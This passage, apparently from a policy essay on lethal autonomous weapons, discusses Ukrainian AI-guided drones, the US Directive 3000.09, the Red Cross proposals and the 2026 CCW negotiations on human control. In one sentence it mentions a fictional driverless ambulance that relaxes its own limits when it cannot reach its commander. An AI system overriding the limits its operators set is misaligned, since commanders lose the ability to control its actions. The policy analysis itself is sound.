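If an autonomous weapon attacks an enemy column in a desert with no civilians within 200 kilometres, all the reasons for a narrow setting in the sensor example apply. But Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns would object just as strongly as ever, because they hold that respect for a person's dignity requires a human to decide whether to kill them. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, but he still defends the intuition that there is something wrong with such targeting.

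Limits on place and time can't answer that objection, but Canning's limit on targets can partly answer it. A gun that destroys a missile kills no one, so there is no death a human ought to have considered. Someone who thinks machines should never kill people can therefore consistently accept Phalanx and reject the sentry gun. That's a better reason for treating the two guns differently than the number of civilians nearby, because parts of the DMZ may be nearly as empty as the sea.

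Hard cases also arise in deserts. In the 1991 Gulf War, tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers surrendered, and one group waved white cloths at a reconnaissance drone launched from an American battleship. The sailors watching the drone's video understood that the soldiers were surrendering.

### Pressure on the limits

Those who want a ban often say that confinement sounds fine but won't last. In 2007 Sparrow gave several reasons for expecting armies to remove people from decisions to fire. Combat was getting faster, especially in the air, and the time available for a decision would soon often be shorter than a person needs. Radio links were a weak point that an enemy could jam or destroy, perhaps disabling a whole robot force at once. And as soon as one state had weapons that could do without supervision, every other state would have a powerful incentive to get them. Sparrow also saw something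 odd in building a machine for its autonomy and then forbidding it to use that autonomy. The manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a plan for a largely robotic force, had assured him that a person would approve every use of lethal force. (The Pentagon cancelled the programme two years later, so nobody found out.)

This is a prediction about supervision, but an unsupervised weapon can still be confined to a narrow setting, as Phalanx is. Around 1980, sailors stopped making the decision to fire because they could not react fast enough, yet four decades later naval Phalanx guns are still used mainly against things that threaten the ship. From the mid-2000s, the US Army used a land version to defend bases in Iraq, including in Baghdad, against rockets and mortar shells. The targets were still objects in flight, but stray rounds would now fall on a city, so the gun fired ammunition that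 destroys itself in the air. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent issue is not autonomy as such but the spread of modern AI into a wider set of operations than the older, more bounded systems had.

Ukraine provides the best evidence on jamming. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by video, and often loses the radio link just before impact. With what soldiers call last-mile navigation, he picks the target while he still has a picture, and software steers the drone over the final stretch. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which summarises a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives these figures:

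- Hit rates rise from between 10 and 20% to between 70 and 80%, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine.
- One company mass-produces a guidance module for $50 to $100.
- In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI, out of about two million that it produced, or one in 200.
- The distance at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and up to two in good conditions.

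A person has still chosen the target, but as the range at which software can take over grows, more can change before the drone strikes. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds and two kilometres in 72. If pilots hand over control as soon as the software can recognise the target, the time in which an ambulance could pull up beside the target grows from a few seconds to more than a minute, and nobody can call the drone off once the link is gone.

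Other drones have more autonomy. An expert quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, says that an operator can guide a drone to the target's area and that, if contact is lost, the drone searches for and identifies the target itself. He doesn't expect operators to disappear soon, because an error on a flight of, say, 200 kilometres could endanger civilians or friendly troops. According to Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Nick Brown of the defence analysts Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them. Recent attacks had hit supply vehicles on the routes to Crimea.

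If Brown is right and no operator approves the targets, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon. Weeks earlier, The Decoder reported a CSIS finding that no weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield could find, select and attack targets by themselves. Both accounts could be true if an operator still confirms each target, which Brown's description leaves open. But with last-mile navigation a person chooses a particular truck, while in what Brown describes the person chooses a region with trucks in it, and roads that supply an army usually carry other people too.

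Jamming doesn't always lead armies to replace human pilots with autonomous systems, however. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that drones trailing a fibre-optic cable now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A cable has no radio signal to jam, so the pilot can see through the drone's camera all the way to the target. The figure comes from one force, and a cable can't stretch 100 miles, but the change shows that an army with a jamming problem may switch to a better link when one is available. The pressure towards autonomy is strongest at distances where no such link is available.

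Sparrow was therefore right that the communications link is a weak point, but too pessimistic about what armies would do about it. He also seems right about rivalry, given that the drones in Zaporizhzhia were Russian. It's harder to say how far the two armies have relaxed limits on where these weapons can be used, because nobody outside them knows what limits they set, but the contrast with Korea is suggestive. On Korea's quiet border, a mistaken shot could start a war, and the buyers of sentry guns asked for safeguards. In Ukraine the war has already started, and a drone that loses its signal is wasted. If that explains the difference, an army's restraint in peacetime is a poor guide to what it will do in war.

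### Who notices when civilians arrive

Even an army that intends to respect the limits has to know when a setting has stopped being narrow. The army confined the weapon because the weapon can't reliably recognise civilians, so the army can't rely on it to detect when civilians have entered the area.

The commander can check before the attack, but her information becomes outdated. Suppose a civilian vehicle uses her four kilometres of road once every ten hours on average, at random times. The chance of at least one vehicle coming is about 18% during a two-hour mission and about 91% over a full day. She may accept the two-hour risk for an important target. But civilians in a war don't travel at random. If someone shells the next town, 200 cars may come down the road in an hour, and her estimate from the quiet week before will no longer apply.

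An operator with live video could see the cars and stop the attack. This works for a sentry gun connected by cable, but not for a drone that the army made autonomous because the enemy was jamming its radio.

A cruder check might work better. A weapon designed to attack tanks could break off whenever it detected people on foot, or ten vehicles where the commander expected three, without having to work out whether anyone was a civilian. It would miss many lawful targets, since infantry often walk beside tanks, and an enemy who learned the rule would make sure that they did. An army that accepts confinement because its machines interpret context poorly ought to accept those missed targets too. It might not keep accepting them in the middle of a losing battle, particularly if an officer can turn the check off as easily as turning Canning's dial.

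Outsiders can hold a state to limits on its autonomous weapons only if they can check those limits. Velez-Green wants states to agree on proper uses of the weapons, ways to verify them and consequences for violators, and he suggests that defensive guns should be stationary and have a short range. An inspector can check both by looking at the gun, but can't check a drone's search area that way because it is set in a few lines of code that the owner can change before the next flight. Investigators could read the code of the drones at Zaporizhzhia only because nobody had encrypted it, and they did so after three people had died.

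## The rules that states have proposed and adopted

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the general laws of war apply to them. Governments and the Red Cross have argued for more than a decade about what else an army should have to do before it uses one. Their proposals turn moral worries into rules that officials can apply. For example, the worry that a machine will do something its users couldn't foresee may become a rule that the army has to test it first. These rules are easier to apply than the moral ideas behind them, but they are usually weaker.

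### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines "appropriate". American diplomats explained in Geneva in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment about using force is different from manual control of the weapon. So the commander who chose her stretch of road carefully and then lost contact with her weapon has exercised judgment, even though she never saw a target.

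Other parts of the directive are more specific. A weapon must finish its attacks within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask a person before it continues, and a drone that has lost its radio link can only break off. Senior officials also have to approve most autonomous weapons twice:

- Before formal development, approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
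- Before the military fields the weapon, it comes from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and again the vice chairman.

The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. All of these officials work for the department that wants the weapon, so Matthias's complaint about armies that govern their own governors applies here. (The under secretary for research and engineering is Emil Michael, who argued with Anthropic over its limits.) Still, the reviews produce a short list of people who approved the weapon, which is more than investigators had after the Patriot deaths.

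The directive exempts some weapons from senior review. These include homing missiles that attack only what an operator has selected, and supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend a ship or a base against a sudden or massed attack, provided they target objects and not people. The 2023 revision added supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. A sentry gun that shot people by itself would need approval, but the directive doesn't forbid it.

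Under these exemptions, an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds on a computer's recommendation can use an ordinary guided bomb, which needs no senior review because a person selected the target. The commander with her stretch of road needs a weapon that senior officials have approved twice, even though she has thought much harder about whom it might kill.

Sari (2026), a legal scholar, still cites the 2023 text. But it is department policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress and only has to notify Congress within 30 days. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Stanciuc reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026), and the command will presumably want to get more of these weapons more quickly.

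### The Red Cross position

In 2021 the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't adequately understand, predict and explain. Armies could use other autonomous weapons within limits on the type of target and the duration, area and scale of the attack. They would have to keep these weapons away from civilians, and a person would have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off.

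The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from the idea that people can answer for a death only if they knew, or should have known, roughly what they were doing. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives mostly practical reasons for the ban on targeting people, though Asaro and Heyns's objection about dignity would also support it. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons could be used without a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort, and to criminals and terrorists.

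Better sensors could remove the worry about surrendering soldiers, though they would also make the weapons more attractive to terrorists. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person would support the ban however good the sensors became. An advantage of working with rules is that diplomats don't have to settle which of these reasons is right.

The ICRC's proposed wording would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person. The quoted part closely follows the Ottawa Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The wording clearly covers a sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters its range. Whether it covers Canning's robot, which searches for rifles, is less clear, because the robot's target profile represents an object but a person is nearly always holding that object.

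For weapons that attack objects, the ICRC wants to allow only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how people use them, and that use can end. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that recognized the bus from a stored image could not detect that change.

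This rule is strict. A civilian petrol station isn't a military objective by nature even if army trucks fill up there, so the drones that Russian operators sent to look for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia would have broken it. Ukraine's Hornets, if they choose their own targets on the roads to Crimea, could attack army trucks but not civilian lorries hired to carry shells. Most soldiers would consider that restriction a significant military disadvantage. Like Canning's rule, this one doesn't protect a tank crew trying to surrender.

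Diplomats call a scheme that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others a "two-tier approach". A government can support one without agreeing to much, because the ban may cover only weapons that the law already forbids. France, Germany and several other European states have proposed versions that ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The Red Cross would also ban weapons that someone might use lawfully, such as an autonomous machine gun in a desert where the only people are enemy soldiers.

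### What the expert group agreed

In 2023 the parties to the CCW, the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, asked a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, kept a running draft. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch called the result "monumental" at a meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

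The most original part is the definition. According to another United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told delegates how to interpret it shortly before they adopted it. A weapon counts as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage targets by itself, whatever its makers intended it for. It still counts if people chose a category of target in advance. But the weapon seems to fall outside the definition if the people planning the attack picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

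On this reading, the Zaporizhzhia drones count as autonomous weapons, because their operators chose propane tanks as a category and left the software to find one. A drone sent after six battle tanks that a scout has just watched park in an orchard doesn't count, even if software decides which of the six to hit. A Patriot presumably counts even in semi-automatic mode, because it is capable of firing without approval. The word "identify" remains contentious. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers objected to in den Bosch's decision to put it back beside "select and engage". They feared it would narrow the definition, since a manufacturer could argue that people had identified the targets when they drew up the target list.

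The prohibitions add little to existing law. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit attacks on civilians, weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate, and any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. States would also refrain from making or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully, but could keep a few for training and developing countermeasures. Critics told the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, that he had borrowed this exception from the treaty on cluster bombs but left out that treaty's reporting duties.

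The rule about effects that people can't anticipate is the most useful of these. Under it, an officer shouldn't launch a weapon if his supplier can't tell him how often its target recogniser makes mistakes. But the rule sets no standard for how precisely he must anticipate the effects, so a careless general could say that he had anticipated some civilian deaths and thought them acceptable.

The part on human control goes furthest beyond existing law. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the last week of negotiations, lists what the draft then required:

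- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a person can assess whether its use is lawful and ethical.
- The army restricts its scale, types of target, time, area and number of attacks.
- Only a person can change its targets or the parameters of its mission.
- People can deactivate or neutralise it.

The third requirement rules out a machine that relaxes its own limits when it can't reach its commander, as the driverless ambulance did in Hepworth and colleagues' story. The December draft was looser and only barred a weapon from changing its parameters "significantly". The deactivation requirement is weaker than it sounds. In the December version, states could meet it by fitting a device that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself. A drone with a self-destruct timer and no antenna would have met the requirement, although nobody could have stopped it during its flight.

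Under the December draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals would remain responsible "for their decisions" about autonomous weapons, because responsibility can't be transferred to machines. States were to investigate incidents, train operators and give them controls they can understand. This is the diplomats' answer to Sparrow, and it is consistent with Himmelreich's view that an officer is responsible for the decision to launch. But declaring that someone is always responsible doesn't help a prosecutor prove intent, and it doesn't compensate a family whose house was destroyed by mistake in a lawful attack.

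### What the last week changed

Austria's delegate called the result "quite below our expectations", saying that a few delegations had demanded large changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. The delegate didn't name the delegations or the paragraphs, but some of the changes are fairly clear.

The limit on targets had already disappeared before the July 2026 draft. Under the earlier December text, states were to confine these weapons to a defined area and to "military objects". The ICRC, which understood "military objects" to mean military objectives by nature, asked for the target limit to be restored. It also asked for a ban on targeting people, which the July draft lacked too, and was still asking for that ban in November.

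The wording on control seems to have changed as well. "Context-appropriate" had replaced "meaningful" long before (UNODA (2026) lists a September side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'"). Human Rights Watch then urged delegates to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". But the phrase in den Bosch used when describing the adopted text was "control and human judgment", and Türkiye's delegate used it too on the last day. If that is the final wording, a government could argue that software such as Arkin's ethical governor supplies the control, as long as a person exercised judgment at some point.

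However, at least one change strengthened the text. In January, observers had complained that it only recommended legal reviews of new weapons, but by the last day the paragraph on reviews used the word "must".

Türkiye's delegate said Türkiye understood each "must" in the text as restating obligations that a state already has, so that it applies to each state only as far as that state's own treaties go. On this reading, the 128 governments that agreed to the text accepted different duties. Türkiye, the United States and Israel, for example, have not joined the First Additional Protocol, which contains the most detailed rules on precautions in attack and on reviewing new weapons.

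The three sets of rules give different answers about the same weapons:

| Weapon | US directive | Red Cross position | Expert group's elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx defending a warship against missiles | Exempt from senior review | Allowed within limits | Allowed with human judgment and control |
| Sentry gun that shoots people by itself | Allowed if senior officials approve it | Banned | Allowed if its use complies with the laws of war |
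| Drone that searches for propane tanks at a petrol station | Allowed if senior officials approve it and the attack is lawful | Banned, as the tanks are not military by nature | Depends on whether the station is a military target and whether people can anticipate and limit the effects |

### The Review Conference

The expert group asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to endorse its text and decide, again by consensus, what to do next. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it launch negotiations on a binding treaty. The United States instead proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

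Russia caused most of the delay. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026) transcribes a preparatory meeting in September at which Russia's delegate agreed to let outside organisations speak on the condition that they accused no state of anything. If they did, Russia would treat its consent to the rules of procedure as void. In November, according to Stanciuc, who draws on Politico and NPR, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers including the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week. The other delegations continued informal talks.

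States reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. An expert group will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and report in 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group may recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

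To agree on a text line by line, 128 governments would probably have to negotiate, but the choice between "negotiate" and "elaborate" still matters. A state that agrees to negotiate a treaty is expected to want one, while a state that agrees to elaborate an instrument can spend two years improving the wording and then decline to be bound by it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, while the ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity.

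Most governments wanted to go further and negotiate binding rules. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a ban, had counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swiss report that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of binding negotiations by the end of the conference. Under a consensus rule, one objection can block a majority that size, and several states objected. Two EU diplomats told Politico that, besides the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye had resisted binding rules.

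Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* says France and Germany both joined a statement that the draft rules were ready for negotiation. At the Review Conference, according to Politico, France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" in place of a binding protocol. These positions are compatible with the statement, because a government can be ready to negotiate and still want a result that binds it only in part or not at all. But neither country should be counted among the states that insisted on a treaty. Even states that wanted one, including Austria and Brazil, softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

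The UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution, has been much more favourable. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a year later it adopted another by 166 to 3. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the 2025 one. In October 2026, according to the ICRC, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees supported a call to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions are not legally binding, and many of the states that voted for them have no autonomous weapons to give up.

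Those states could still negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. They could then adopt the ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the CCW's consensus rule has blocked. The main military powers would almost certainly not join, as they did not join either earlier treaty.

### Whether existing law is enough

In September, Russia's delegate argued against new rules. He said the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. He also said autonomous weapons have big advantages for complying with the law.

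Part of this argument is persuasive. The rule of distinction doesn't mention rifles or aircraft, and it has outlasted many changes in both. It is already illegal to send a weapon into a village if it can't tell soldiers from villagers, and a special ban might lead to more villagers being killed if autonomous weapons can tell them apart better than human soldiers do.

The usual reply is that existing law presupposes a human who judges. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, for example, requires an army to cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military one. When the drafters wrote that in the 1970s, they could assume that somebody would normally be in a position to notice. If a drone with no radio link searches a district for three hours, nothing it finds can become apparent to anyone. An army could then comply with the wording of the rule by making sure that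 nobody could find out what the target was.

A delegate quoted in a United Nations transcript gave the related reason that, without human control, it would be hard to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime. Austria's delegate worried that each state would otherwise interpret the law for itself. Türkiye's reading of "must" suggests that this is already happening.

Russia could answer that if the law already presupposes human judgment, nobody needs a treaty to say so. But then saying so should cost Russia very little. A government that fights hard to keep an obvious requirement out of a binding text probably expects the requirement to restrict it. (It might also simply dislike giving its enemies another rule to accuse it of breaking.)

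Opponents of a treaty also argue that binding rules would restrain only law-abiding states. Recent withdrawals from the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, give this argument some support. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never joined the treaty and was using mines in Ukraine. States could likewise leave a ban on autonomous weapons that target people if an enemy's machines were killing their infantry and the ban kept them from using such machines themselves.

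The argument that an army should not be bound by rules its enemies break does not hold in general. Some armies shoot prisoners, but that does not entitle the rest to do so. Giving up an effective weapon, however, might lose a war, while sparing prisoners rarely does. The argument is therefore a serious objection to the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It is a much weaker objection to requirements to test a weapon, limit its area or name the officers who oversee it, because a competent army would want to do most of those things anyway.

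Precise rules also help after an attack, even if the attacker never intended to follow them. To show that the Zaporizhzhia strike broke existing law, investigators need to establish how the Russian army was using the petrol station, or thought Ukraine was using it, and what the operators expected to happen to people living nearby. Under the Red Cross rule about military objectives by nature, they would need only the list of targets in the drone's code, which they have already read.
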